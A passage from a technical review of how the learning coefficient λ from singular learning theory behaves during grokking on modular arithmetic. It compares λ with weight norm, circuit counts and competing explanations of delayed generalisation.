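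λ is also defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. A random walk that starts from such a network tends to drift towards lower loss. The hackathon team tried to prevent this by letting the walk move only at right angles to the gradient. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) obtained stable estimates throughout training by pulling the walk strongly back towards its starting point, but had no theory of why this works. The first part of a grokking curve, where the training loss is still falling, is therefore harder to interpret than the later decline.

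### The average of 100 runs

The most thorough measurements come from Cullen and colleagues, who averaged 100 runs with different random seeds. They used p = 53 and a network with 1,024 hidden neurons and 162,816 weights, which they trained by default on 40 per cent of the table, or about 1,120 entries. The network fitted these entries almost at once but did badly on the rest for a long time. The estimated λ rose and then fell as test accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The curves looked similar when Cullen and colleagues varied p, the number of hidden neurons, the learning rate and the weight decay.

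λ peaked before test accuracy jumped, so a fall in λ might give early warning of generalisation. An average over 100 runs is weak evidence for this, because the runs may generalise at different times and averaging obscures the order of events within each one.

Cullen and colleagues also looked at how the learning rate affects the delay. They defined the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and test accuracy over the whole run, and set it to zero if the final test accuracy was below 95 per cent. A network that memorises the training set at once but gets almost no test examples right until 60 per cent of the way through the run has a severity of about 0.6. Higher learning rates led to lower severity and a lower peak in λ. Their suggested interpretation is that large steps steer training away from complex regions, which shortens the memorising period. A higher learning rate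 also moves the network further at each step, which could shorten the delay whatever happens to λ.

The Hessian trace adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. In the same runs, it rose and fell with λ until the network had generalised. After that, λ continued to fall until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise.

The Hessian trace can rise while λ falls. For example, the loss u² + v² has a trace of 4 and λ = 1. If training changes it to 10u², so that v no longer affects the loss, the trace rises to 20 and λ falls to 1/2. Cullen and colleagues think weight decay has a similar effect late in training, when it continues to simplify the network's representation and makes the loss steeper in the directions that still affect it.

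The close agreement before that point may partly come from the method of estimation. In theory, every parabolic direction adds one half to λ, however shallow it is. In the estimate, a shallow direction counts for less, because the pull towards the starting point limits the random walk more than the loss does. With the sampler settings that Cullen and colleagues report, a direction with curvature h should contribute

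½ · 30h / (30h + 5).

This is close to one half for a steep direction but only about 3h for a very shallow one. In a network with many shallow directions, the estimate would therefore rise and fall with the trace even if the theoretical λ stayed the same.

### Weight norm and other measures

Readers of the DevInterp result asked whether a simpler quantity would follow the test loss just as well. They suggested the weight norm and the average log-probability that the network assigns to all possible answers on the training inputs. When a network has only memorised its training data, its answers to new problems are unrelated to the correct ones, so its test loss mostly reflects how confident it is, which can be measured without test data.

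One reader retrained the network on half the table and found that the weight norm followed nearly the same curve as λ. The developers' own plot looked very similar, and they concluded that the two quantities measure basically the same thing in this set-up.

The learning coefficient λ and the weight norm measure different things in general. In the free energy formula, λ multiplies log n, while the weight norm affects only the constant term, and only if the prior favours small weights. For example, if we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function and λ is unchanged, but the weight norm can be very different. Weight decay pushes the network towards the smallest weights that compute its function, which may be why the two measures agree during grokking. One SLT researcher guessed that the simpler solution happens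 to have smaller weights in this case.

A transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained on a regression task is a clear counterexample. Each input contained several pairs of x and y generated by the same linear rule, and the network had to predict the next y. Between about 40,000 and 320,000 training steps, the estimated λ fell while the weight norm grew. Many weights in the final normalisation layer also shrank to zero during this period, so the output no longer depended on many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in λ. Curvature did not follow λ consistently either, and it revealed only one of the four stage boundaries they found with λ.

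The same network also gives a reason not to treat a fall in λ as a sign of better generalisation. During this period, the network kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones.

Weight norm also has problems as an indicator of grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with a clear delay and found a lower norm at generalisation than at memorisation in every one. The norm at memorisation did not predict how long the network would take to generalise, but the speed of its decline did. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) treats the norm as a control that causally affects the delay. However, *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* shows that other kinds of regularisation, such as a penalty that favours sparse weights, can also produce grokking, and that the Euclidean norm often grows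 in such cases.

Other measures also rise and fall during grokking. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* reports this pattern for a measure of network complexity, and *Less is More* (2025) reports it for the local dimension of a network's representations, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary around a typical point. The *Less is More* experiment used addition modulo 197 and computed the dimension on training data, as researchers do with λ. In two runs with too little training data to generalise, the dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat. Such runs are a useful control, because a fall in λ is good evidence of generalisation only if λ does not also fall in networks that never generalise.

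In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compared λ with a measure from mechanistic interpretability. They trained a small network on addition modulo 53 and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They then calculated each feature's share of the total activation. The exponential of the entropy of these shares gives an effective number of features, which is 50 if 50 features have equal shares and lower if a few of them dominate.

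The effective number of features dropped sharply just as the network generalised, whereas λ declined smoothly. This difference in shape is more informative than their correlation of 0.908, because two curves that both decline over a run can correlate strongly even if they fall at different times. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the sharp drop marks the change from a memorised table, spread over many overlapping features, to a compact rule. They call the analysis exploratory, and they did not look for the circuit itself. If they are right, the feature count shows more precisely than λ when the change happened, at least in this run.

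Runs like those of Nanda and colleagues and of He and colleagues would best show what λ follows, because test loss and weight norm moved at different times in them and λ could not have tracked both. The reader who plotted the weight norm used a larger training set to speed up grokking, which also left less time for such differences to appear.

A stronger test would compare networks with matching norms. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes such a control for spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a network's representations vary across directions. With the norm matched, the evidence still suggested that a fall in entropy was the immediate signal of generalisation. If λ passed a similar test, the objection about weight norm would be much weaker.

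### Two tasks and one decline

In another experiment, a one-layer transformer learned addition and multiplication modulo 113 at the same time, and a marker in each problem showed which operation to use. The training set always contained 16,900 problems, and additions made up between 30 and 70 per cent of them. The experimenter expected the two operations to grok at different times and λ to show a separate stage for each.

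The more common operation grokked sooner, probably because it had more training data. If no problem appeared twice, a training set with 65 per cent additions covered 86 per cent of the addition table but only 46 per cent of the multiplication table.

The estimated λ rose quickly as the network fitted its training data and then declined once. The decline began earlier when the mixture was more uneven, so λ reflected how early the dominant operation generalised. But its curve had a similar shape for every mixture, with no separate stages for addition and multiplication.

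The test curves alone cannot establish that this is a failure to detect something important, though it looks like one. They show when the network's answers become correct, and a circuit can form long before then. The network may also use some of the same components for both operations. *The Discrete-Log Clock* showed that multiplication becomes addition when one writes the numbers as exponents, so the same later layers could in principle compute both.

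To show that λ missed a stage, a circuit analysis would first have to find two largely separate circuits, then track each with its own progress measures, using ordinary frequencies for addition and frequencies over the exponents for multiplication. If the network finished removing one memorised table well before it began removing the other, but λ declined without a pause in between, λ would have missed a stage. If the two cleanups overlapped, their effects on λ would merge into a single decline. If the network removed both tables together, a single decline would be correct.

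Such an analysis would also need an estimate of how much λ should fall when the network generalises on one operation, since a small drop could be indistinguishable from noise. Training the same network on each operation alone would give a rough estimate.

The loss in this experiment had frequent sharp spikes, and changing the optimiser, the learning rate schedule and other settings did not remove them. The experimenter therefore plotted rolling averages of the loss, and suspected the spikes also made the λ curves rough. A short plateau between two declines would be easy to miss in data this noisy.

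The result still matters for one of the main arguments for using λ, which Hoogland and colleagues make when they present it as an alternative to progress measures: λ can detect changes before anyone understands the mechanism. They expect only large changes to appear as separate stages. Learning a whole operation seems large enough, at least in a network that has only two to learn. They also point to later work that estimates λ on different kinds of data. Separate estimates for the addition and multiplication problems might show two declines where the combined estimate shows one.

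### Why λ falls here and rises in the superposition model

In every transition that Chen and colleagues observed in the superposition model, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. When a network groks, λ falls while the training loss is already close to zero. The free energy formula shows how different these changes are. If a network moves from one region of parameter space to another, and we ignore the constants, the free energy changes by

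n ΔL + Δλ log n,

where ΔL and Δλ are again the changes in loss and learning coefficient.

In the superposition model, ΔL and Δλ have opposite signs, so the preferred polygon depends on the number of samples. In grokking, ΔL is close to zero and Δλ is negative, so the free energy falls at any sample size above 1. The constant term probably does not reverse this, since a prior that favours small weights also favours the generalising solution in the runs where the weight norm falls.

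If the generalising solution had a λ only 10 lower than the memorising one, then with 1,120 training examples (log n of about 7) its free energy would be about 70 lower and its posterior weight roughly 10³⁰ times as large. Yet training reaches the memorising solution first.

The early part of a grokking run is more like the superposition model. While the network fits its training data, the training loss falls and λ rises. λ falls only afterwards, while the loss stays nearly constant.

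This later stage does not fit easily with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every dynamical transition has a Bayesian counterpart. Such a counterpart would require the two regions to swap ranks at some sample size, but under the formula they never swap if λ falls and the loss does not rise.

However, the formula compares fixed regions, and the set of memorising solutions changes with each new training example, because a network that has memorised 1,000 entries will usually get the next one wrong. A table may also be simpler to store than the rule only while it has few entries. The preference could then switch from memorising to generalising as the training set grows. This would be a kind of Bayesian transition, but it requires the λ of the memorising solution to grow with the amount of data.

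Hoogland and colleagues encountered the same problem in their transformers, where λ fell during several stages. They note that existing theories of development, which describe networks becoming more complex, do not explain these decreases. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but they consider a full explanation an open problem.

### Which solution and when

Because n stays fixed during a run, the free energy formula cannot predict when training will reach the preferred solution, and Cullen and colleagues leave that question to the optimiser's dynamics. They still consider the Bayesian ranking relevant to training. Under some conditions, noise makes stochastic gradient descent behave roughly like a random walk that samples from a posterior and would eventually spend most of its time in the region with the lowest free energy. The time it takes to get there depends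 on the route, which the free energies of the two endpoints do not describe. The delay may not require a Bayesian explanation. For example, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, show that training with a small amount of weight decay first fits the data and then drifts slowly towards smaller weights.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the difference in free energy can predict the delay before grokking. He trained 500 small networks on 40 per cent of the addition table for p = 53, and 168 of them grokked. For each of these, he estimated λ before and after grokking and calculated the change in free energy. He hypothesised, based on the Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions, that the time to grok depends exponentially on this change. The relation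 went in the direction he expected, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in timing.

The analogy with chemistry suggests why. The Arrhenius law relates the speed of a reaction to the height of the energy barrier that molecules must cross, not to the difference in energy between the start and the end. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature, but the barrier is too high for it to turn into graphite on any practical timescale. Lakkapragada therefore suggests a method for estimating the barrier between two regions of parameter space as a next step.

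He also tried the same test on 60 superposition models and judged the result inconclusive. The relation sloped upwards when he smoothed the loss curve before identifying transitions, and downwards when he used a simpler method without smoothing.

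## What the learning coefficient counts in modular addition

A fall in λ during grokking implies that the rule is simpler than the memorised table, but it does not show how much simpler, or which parts of the network contribute to λ. Two studies of modular addition help answer these questions. In the 2023 hackathon project *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated λ for trained networks whose circuits they could also count. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for λ in networks that square their inputs. In both studies λ grew linearly with the modulus p, but their results differ on whether it also grows with network size.

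### The rule and a random table

Panickssery and Vaintrob used a small network without attention. It turns each number into a learned embedding, passes the two embeddings through separate linear maps, adds the results and applies a GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. A final layer of weights produces the p logits. They trained such networks for five primes up to 53 and averaged the estimates over five runs for each prime.

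The averages lay very close to a straight line in p, with a slope close to 8. The theoretical prediction was an effective dimension of 4p for a network with a single circuit. Panickssery and Vaintrob had expected to miss the theoretical value by more than a factor of ten, so they took this result as strong encouragement for SLT. They left the derivation of 4p to another post, but the number fits a simple count, since a circuit for one frequency needs two coordinates to place each of the p numbers on a circle and two more for each of the p possible answers.

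After seeing the result, they guessed that the factor of two arises because the random walk explores settings in which at least two circuits survive. All their networks had learned at least four. The units are also in some doubt, because their definition makes the effective dimension twice λ, but they also call the dimension itself the learning coefficient. The slopes may therefore be off by a factor of two when we translate them into λ.

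To measure memorisation on its own, Panickssery and Vaintrob replaced addition with a random commutative operation, which gives each pair of inputs a random answer regardless of their order. There is no rule to find, so a network can only memorise the table. They tried values of p up to 40, but the number of parameters in their networks grew linearly with p while the table grew as p², so the networks could not fit the larger tables well. They put most trust in the results for p from 5 to 25, where the estimated learning coefficient was almost exactly 0.8p² plus a constant. Since they trained on 80 per cent of the table, 0.8p² is the number of examples the network had to memorise.

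If we ignore the constant, the two curves cross at p = 10. By p = 25, the curve for the random table is at 500 and the line for addition is at 200. The reliable ranges of the two experiments barely overlap, but the memorising networks also had a higher λ at the larger sizes.

The result for random tables also matters for the Bayesian account of grokking, in which a transition from memorising to generalising requires the λ of the memorising solution to grow with the amount of data. For random tables, this λ roughly equals the number of stored examples. For p = 53, the line 8p gives the rule a λ of 424, so the rule would become the simpler solution once the training set covered about 15 per cent of the table. However, Panickssery and Vaintrob changed the number of examples only by changing p, so they did not test whether λ grows with the training set when p stays the same.

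They also warned that modular addition is an unusual test case for SLT. The table is finite and has no noise, while the theory concerns the limit of unlimited samples. The task also has p possible answers for only p² problems, whereas Watanabe's results assume far fewer outputs than samples.

### Four circuits or seven

Panickssery and Vaintrob counted one circuit for each frequency that a network used, and identified each circuit by the circle that the embeddings form at its frequency. At p = 53, their networks had four to seven circuits, but the estimates of λ were all within about 10 per cent of one another.

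A count based on curvature should behave differently. If we call a change to the weights harmless when at least one circuit survives it, then any change that damages only one circuit is harmless, and the effective dimension is zero. If we call a change harmless only when every circuit survives, the dimension grows in proportion to the number of circuits. The estimates were neither zero nor proportional to the number of circuits.

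SLT's explanation is easiest to see with two circuits. Let u be the damage to one circuit and v the damage to the other, and suppose that either circuit can solve the task alone. The loss then behaves like u²v², which is zero if u or v is zero. The values of u and v that give a loss below ε fill an area of about √ε · log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2. A single circuit with loss u² has the same λ, because the second circuit adds only the logarithmic factor. If the network needed both circuits, the loss would behave like u² + v², and λ would be 1.

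Multiplying the two terms has some justification. Cross-entropy, a common loss for choosing among several answers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Each frequency's circuit increases the lead of the right answer's logit. Once that lead is large, cross-entropy falls exponentially as it grows, so adding the circuits' leads together multiplies their effects on the loss.

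Panickssery and Vaintrob acknowledged that a network with several circuits usually has a much lower loss than the product of its parts would suggest. The circuits are also less interchangeable than assumed in the argument, since losing a single key frequency made the predictions of Nanda and colleagues' transformer much less accurate.

They also expected the independence to hold only in a middle range of regularisation. With strong regularisation the circuits are small, and a simple statistical model predicts that λ grows in proportion to their number. With weak regularisation the circuits are large and the estimate breaks down.

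A further problem arises if at least two circuits have to survive, as in their explanation of the factor of two. With three circuits, the loss would behave like u²v² + u²w² + v²w², which is zero only if at least two of u, v and w are zero. Then λ is 1 where two circuits are intact and the third is broken, but only 3/4 where all three are intact. More generally, if all circuits are equally complex, λ for c intact circuits is c/(c − 1) times its value for a single circuit, which is 1.33 times for four circuits and 1.17 times for seven. The difference between these ratios is small enough to be roughly consistent with the measurements, but neither ratio is close to two.

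Vaintrob later developed another account, in which λ measures how efficient the circuits are. *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* treats a network as a collection of circuits, each with a complexity and an amount by which it lowers the logarithm of the loss. Both quantities add up over the circuits, so seven circuits have a higher total complexity than four, which at first seems to contradict the earlier result.

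An example shows how the two can be compatible. Suppose that each circuit divides the loss by 10 and that one in a thousand weight settings implements it. Reaching a loss of 10⁻⁴ takes four circuits, which leaves a fraction 10⁻¹² of the settings. Reaching 10⁻⁷ takes seven circuits and leaves 10⁻²¹. In both cases the fraction is the cube of the loss, so λ = 3. The value of λ depends on how much complexity each circuit adds for a given improvement in the loss, not on the number of circuits.

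*Memorization-generalization in practice* extends this account to the random walk used to estimate λ. The walk's temperature sets how much excess loss is allowed. As the temperature rises, noise should destroy the least efficient circuits first. At the temperature SLT researchers normally use, λ would reflect the least efficient circuit that is still more efficient than memorising. If researchers varied the temperature, the estimate of λ should stay flat for a while and then jump when the next group of circuits fails. The length of each flat stretch would show how much the circuits in that group together improve the loss.

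Changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which leaves the theoretical λ unchanged because λ is defined in the limit of very small excess loss. An estimate of λ at a finite temperature can still change, so varying the temperature would show the shape of the loss at several scales.

### Counting directions in a network that squares

Cullen and colleagues chose a network simple enough to derive λ from its weights. It has K hidden neurons, each with 2p input weights, one for each possible value of a and one for each possible value of b. A neuron adds the weights for the given a and b, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by p output weights, one for each possible answer. The network's output is the sum over all its neurons.

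A neuron therefore has 3p weights, but one combination of them is free. Doubling all its input weights makes the square four times as large, and dividing its output weights by four restores the original output. This leaves 3p − 1 directions that change what the neuron contributes. If all these directions are independent across the K neurons and the loss is parabolic in each, every one adds one half to λ:

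λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

The formula requires that every neuron is active and that no neuron's contribution can be rebuilt from the others'. Cullen and colleagues expect these conditions to hold for typical weights. If some neurons are inactive or redundant, Cullen and colleagues replace K with a smaller number, the effective width. A trained network's weights are far from typical, so the effective width is the important unknown.

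The count also has a ceiling. The network receives only p² different inputs and gives p outputs for each, so p³ numbers describe its behaviour on the whole table. At a typical solution, λ cannot exceed half of that, which is about 74,400 for p = 53. The formula reaches this ceiling at about 940 neurons. Cullen and colleagues give a ceiling about twice as high, which would be right if the network could receive any list of 2p numbers as input.

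Some evidence suggests that random sampling can recover counts of this type. Lakkapragada trained linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a narrow middle layer of r neurons. Theory gives λ = r(200 − r)/2 for these networks once the free directions are removed. His estimates followed a curve of the same shape, though its coefficients were 13 to 14 per cent too small.

For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues use a model of early training in which the input weights stay at their random starting values. Only the output weights then adjust to fit the data. The squared sums become fixed features, and the network is an ordinary linear regression with K weights for each of the p answers. Its learning coefficient is p/2 times the number of linearly independent features. That number is at most K and at least 2p − 1, so for the widths used in the experiments

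p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2.

The lower limit comes from the inputs. An input consists of 2p zeros and ones, but the p entries for a and the p entries for b each add up to 1, which leaves 2p − 1 independent dimensions. The upper limit is more realistic for random weights, because squaring such sums can produce p² independent features, far more than K in these networks.

### How few neurons the rule would have to use

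Cullen and colleagues' default network has p = 53, so by these formulas each effective neuron adds 158/2 = 79 to λ after the features have formed. They do not make this calculation themselves.

| Solution | Directions that count | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower limit | 53 × 105 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, upper limit | 53 × 1,024 | 27,136 |
| Generalising, all 1,024 neurons effective | 1,024 × 158 | 80,896 |
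| Generalising, 343 neurons effective | 343 × 158 | 27,097 |
| Generalising, 35 neurons effective | 35 × 158 | 2,765 |

The formulas predict that λ would roughly triple as the network generalises if every neuron stayed effective, but the measured λ falls. For λ to fall, the generalising solution can use at most 343 effective neurons if the memorising solution is at its upper limit, and at most 35 if it is at its lower limit. With the upper limit, the threshold is about a third of K at any width, because each neuron counts for p directions when its features are fixed and 3p − 1 when they are free.

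Part of the mismatch arises because the two formulas count parameters differently. The memorising formula includes only the output weights, which are a third of the network's parameters. The free energy formula is used to compare regions of the same parameter space, so a fair comparison would also let the input weights vary around the memorising solution. Varying them can only add directions that affect the loss, so the memorising λ should be at least 27,136 if the features are independent.

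Because Cullen and colleagues estimate λ from the training data alone, we can also find an approximate upper limit for the measured λ. The default training set has about 1,120 entries with 53 outputs each, and at a typical solution that fits the data, λ cannot exceed half the product of these numbers, which is just under 30,000. The memorising λ should therefore lie between about 27,000 and 30,000. For λ to fall, the generalising solution must have fewer than roughly 343 to 375 effective neurons, so the correction hardly changes the conclusion.

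The theorem for fixed features also assumes that they fit the whole table, including the test entries, so it does not apply to a network that has only memorised its training data. In the default network, fixed features could not fit even the training data exactly, because each answer has only 1,024 output weights to match about 1,120 training values. The input weights probably have to change a little for the squared error to reach zero.

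When Cullen and colleagues varied the settings of the random walk, estimates for the same network differed by orders of magnitude. The measurements do not show which estimates are right, so the team kept the settings fixed and compared only how the estimates scale.

The final λ grew linearly with p in networks of several widths, as in the earlier project. This only weakly supports the formula, because at a fixed width both K(3p − 1)/2 and the memorising value pK/2 are linear in p, so linear growth cannot show that a network of this kind has learned the rule. Linear growth was more informative in the earlier project because the random tables gave quadratic growth.

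### The disagreement over width

The two studies' results differ for larger networks. Panickssery and Vaintrob compared networks that differed in size by more than a factor of three. The estimated learning coefficient, λ, was slightly higher in the larger networks, but it grew much less than the number of parameters. They considered this correct because adding redundant parameters should leave the learning coefficient unchanged.

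Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, although networks of every width eventually generalised. They concluded that a wide network is not a narrow one with unused neurons added, because unused neurons would leave λ unchanged.

The networks differed in several ways that may explain this.

| | 2023 networks | 2026 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Learned embedding | Fixed unit for each number |
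| Hidden neurons | GELU | Square |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Frequencies at p = 53 | 4 to 7 | Not counted |
| λ in larger networks | Slightly higher | Higher in proportion to width |

The choice of loss function seems the most likely explanation. With squared error, every output has a target value, so any change to an active neuron that affects an output also affects the loss. With cross-entropy, once the correct logit is well above the others, small changes to the wrong logits have almost no effect on the loss, so extra neurons can vary more freely.

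The amount each memorised example adds to the estimate differs in the same direction. In the 2023 networks, it was about one. With squared error and fixed features, it would be as much as p/2, or 26.5 for p = 53, because the network has to match all 53 outputs. This holds as long as there are more neurons than examples.

The input layer may also matter. McCracken and colleagues found that a learned embedding leads to few frequencies, while fixed input units lead to all of them. The four to seven circuits in the 2023 networks fit this pattern. The 2026 networks may therefore use all 26 frequencies for p = 53 and spread the computation over many more neurons.

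Weak weight decay is another possible explanation. Cullen and colleagues used a default value of 0.00001, which may be too small to shrink neurons left over from memorisation to zero. A wider network would have more of these neurons, and they would add to λ even though the rule does not need them.

Finally, the growth may come partly from the estimation method. The random-walk estimate partly counts shallow directions, and a wider network has more of them. The pull towards the starting point was also the same at every width. The estimate could therefore rise with K even if the theoretical λ did not.

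Researchers could separate these explanations by training both designs with both losses at several widths, using the same sampler throughout. Comparing one network of each type would not be enough, because the architecture can reverse the ranking of solutions by λ. Lakkapragada mentions an experiment on fitting a sine wave in which a wide ReLU network represented memorisation and a linear model built from waves represented generalisation. The wide network had the lower λ, which he attributed to its many redundant parameters.

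### Finding the effective width from the circuit

Cullen and colleagues define the effective width as the number of neurons with at least one nonzero output weight. Few weights in a trained network are exactly zero, so this definition would count nearly every neuron. Researchers therefore have to decide which neurons contribute to the outputs, and ablation can help. A neuron should not count if removing it leaves the outputs unchanged on the whole addition table.

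Ablation does not detect all redundancy, because two neurons can both be active while computing nearly the same thing. He et al. found that in a similar network, a single frequency comes to dominate each neuron. If we treat each neuron as a pure wave of one frequency, we can use our knowledge of the algorithm to estimate how many neurons can be independent.

At a single frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, a neuron's input weights combine the four waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Squaring the sum gives a weighted sum of ten terms, which are the four squares and the six products of different waves. Every neuron at that frequency uses the same ten terms, so at most ten of these neurons can have linearly independent outputs. The outputs of any others are linear combinations of those.

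If redundant neurons do not count towards the effective width, that width is at most 50 for a network with five frequencies and 260 for one that uses all 26. The formula then gives a λ of at most 3,950 for the first and 20,540 for the second. Both are below the memorising value of 27,136, so a network that learned clean waves could show a fall in λ even if it used every frequency. Unlike the threshold of 343, these limits do not depend on the number of neurons.

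This estimate is rough. The formula leaves out directions in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance, and redundant neurons can still add to λ through those directions. Real neurons also contain traces of other frequencies, which can make their contributions independent.

The estimate also makes it harder to explain why λ grows with width. In networks made of clean waves, the effective width should stop growing once each frequency has ten independent neurons. If λ keeps growing in proportion to K, either the neurons are not clean, the neglected directions are important, or the estimates are misleading. Researchers could check the first possibility by measuring how much of each neuron's input weights lies outside its main frequency.

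Researchers could also calculate the effective width throughout a grokking run and compare it with the estimated λ. If the two fell together, with λ dropping by about 79 for each effective neuron lost once the sampler had been calibrated, the circuit would explain what λ counts. If λ fell while the effective width stayed the same, the formula would omit the main cause of the fall. Neither study made this comparison. Panickssery and Vaintrob counted frequencies but not effective neurons, and Cullen and colleagues used the effective width in their theory but did not measure it in their trained networks.

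## Competing explanations of the delay before generalisation

An explanation of the delay must account for why training eventually favours the generalising solution and why it takes so long to reach it. Researchers have proposed several reasons for each, most of which do not involve the learning coefficient λ. A circuit found after grokking shows what the network computes, and a difference in λ shows which of two solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer, but neither gives the number of training steps before the network generalises.

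### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) base the preference on weight norm. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, so training pushes the logits up even after accuracy is perfect. Weight decay shrinks the weights. A network that contains a memorised table and the rule can lower its total loss by shifting norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

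A difference in circuit efficiency produces a delay only if the more efficient circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all examples and one correct only on the training examples. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the first table needed less parameter norm than the second for the same output but was slower to strengthen, the test loss fell long after the training loss. When the first table needed more norm than the second, the test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened equally fast, the two losses fell together.

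Whether the rule is more efficient than memorising may depend on the size of the training set. A memorising network must store another answer for every new training example, which requires a larger parameter norm, whereas a network that uses the rule already gives the right answer. Varma and colleagues concluded that there must be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Below that size, training should favour memorising.

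They tested the premise on one-layer transformers with p = 113. They trained networks on random labels to isolate memorising, and on large datasets to isolate the rule. For the networks trained on large datasets, they checked that more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits came from the waves that the known circuit uses. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, while the generalising networks did not. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

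The theory also predicted an effect that no one had reported, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small part of it. If the part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Accuracy went from near-perfect to near-zero within a narrow range of dataset sizes, and this range was almost the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The networks had already learned the rule and then lost it, which a theory in which the rule is merely hard to find would not predict. This is good evidence that training favours one solution over the other.

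Near the critical size, a network might also learn a mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly. This semi-grokking is possible under the theory but not guaranteed. Varma and colleagues looked for it in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, or 12 to 16 per cent of the table. At least six runs ended that way, including one with 83 per cent test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

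Varma and colleagues leave the timing largely unexplained, listing as open questions why the generalising circuit develops more slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

### The same argument with λ

The SLT argument about grokking has the same form, except that SLT researchers measure each solution's complexity by its learning coefficient λ instead of its weight norm.

If the lines from the 2023 hackathon project hold at p = 113, the rule becomes simpler than the memorised table at 8p examples, or about 900. Varma and colleagues chose their range of 1,500 to 2,050 examples to lie slightly above their estimate of the critical size. The two break-even points are of the same order of magnitude, but this is weak evidence that the underlying measures are related, because the networks had different architectures and the hackathon project went no higher than p = 53.

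Weight decay hardly affects ungrokking, but this does not help to choose between the circuit and learning-coefficient accounts, because neither a circuit's efficiency nor a solution's learning coefficient λ depends on the strength of weight decay.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on 90 per cent of the addition table for p = 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose, which circuit efficiency, as Varma and colleagues define it, does not explain. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking without weight decay shows that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect.

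If someone estimated λ during this run and found that it fell, λ would track generalisation where weight norm does not. If λ rose or stayed flat, neither would track it. Even if λ fell, SLT would lack its usual explanation for why training favours low λ, which is the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Plain gradient descent has no such noise because it uses the whole training set at every step.

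### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by the speed at which a network changes its features. In what researchers call lazy training, the weights w move so little from their starting values w₀ that the output is almost linear in the change:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

On one account, a network groks if it first fits the training data lazily, with features unsuited to the task, and only later learns better ones. In lazy training, the network fits the data using the random features it started with, as in a linear regression. With squared error, this amounts to predicting from the training examples with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel. In rich training, the features change.

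Multiplying a network's output by a large number makes the network lazier, meaning that tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data and the features hardly change. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a network to learn the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. This takes on the order of D² examples with fixed features and on the order of D with learned features. For dataset sizes in between, increasing the output scale lengthened the delay, and reducing it made the delay disappear. The delay also grew when the starting features suited the task less well.

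Changing the output scale had the same effect on the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. In a network trained on images of handwritten digits, Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by changing the output scale while leaving the size of the starting weights unchanged. They conclude that large starting weights caused grokking in earlier studies by making networks lazy. These results are strong evidence that slow feature learning controls the delay, since a single setting could lengthen or remove it in quite different networks. But Kumar and colleagues do not derive how many steps the change takes.

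Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, explain why a network's starting features are so unsuited to modular addition. At the start, the network treats the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so a method that kept these features fixed would do equally well, on average, on any version of the task with the numbers relabelled. They proved that such a method cannot achieve a small error over the whole table unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of all possible examples. They also proved that fixed features can fit the training data exactly at realistic widths. Together, the two results account for the memorising phase. However, most grokking experiments do train on a constant fraction of the table, often 30 to 50 per cent, so whether the first result rules out generalisation in those experiments depends largely on the size of the constant.

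For the later phase, Mohamadi and colleagues used another measure of weight size, the largest absolute value of any weight, because Adam, the optimiser in most grokking experiments, tends to limit it. They proved that a two-layer network with squaring neurons can generalise from roughly p^(5/3) of the p² examples if it separates the right answers from the wrong ones by a large margin relative to this value. In their experiments, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed drastically.

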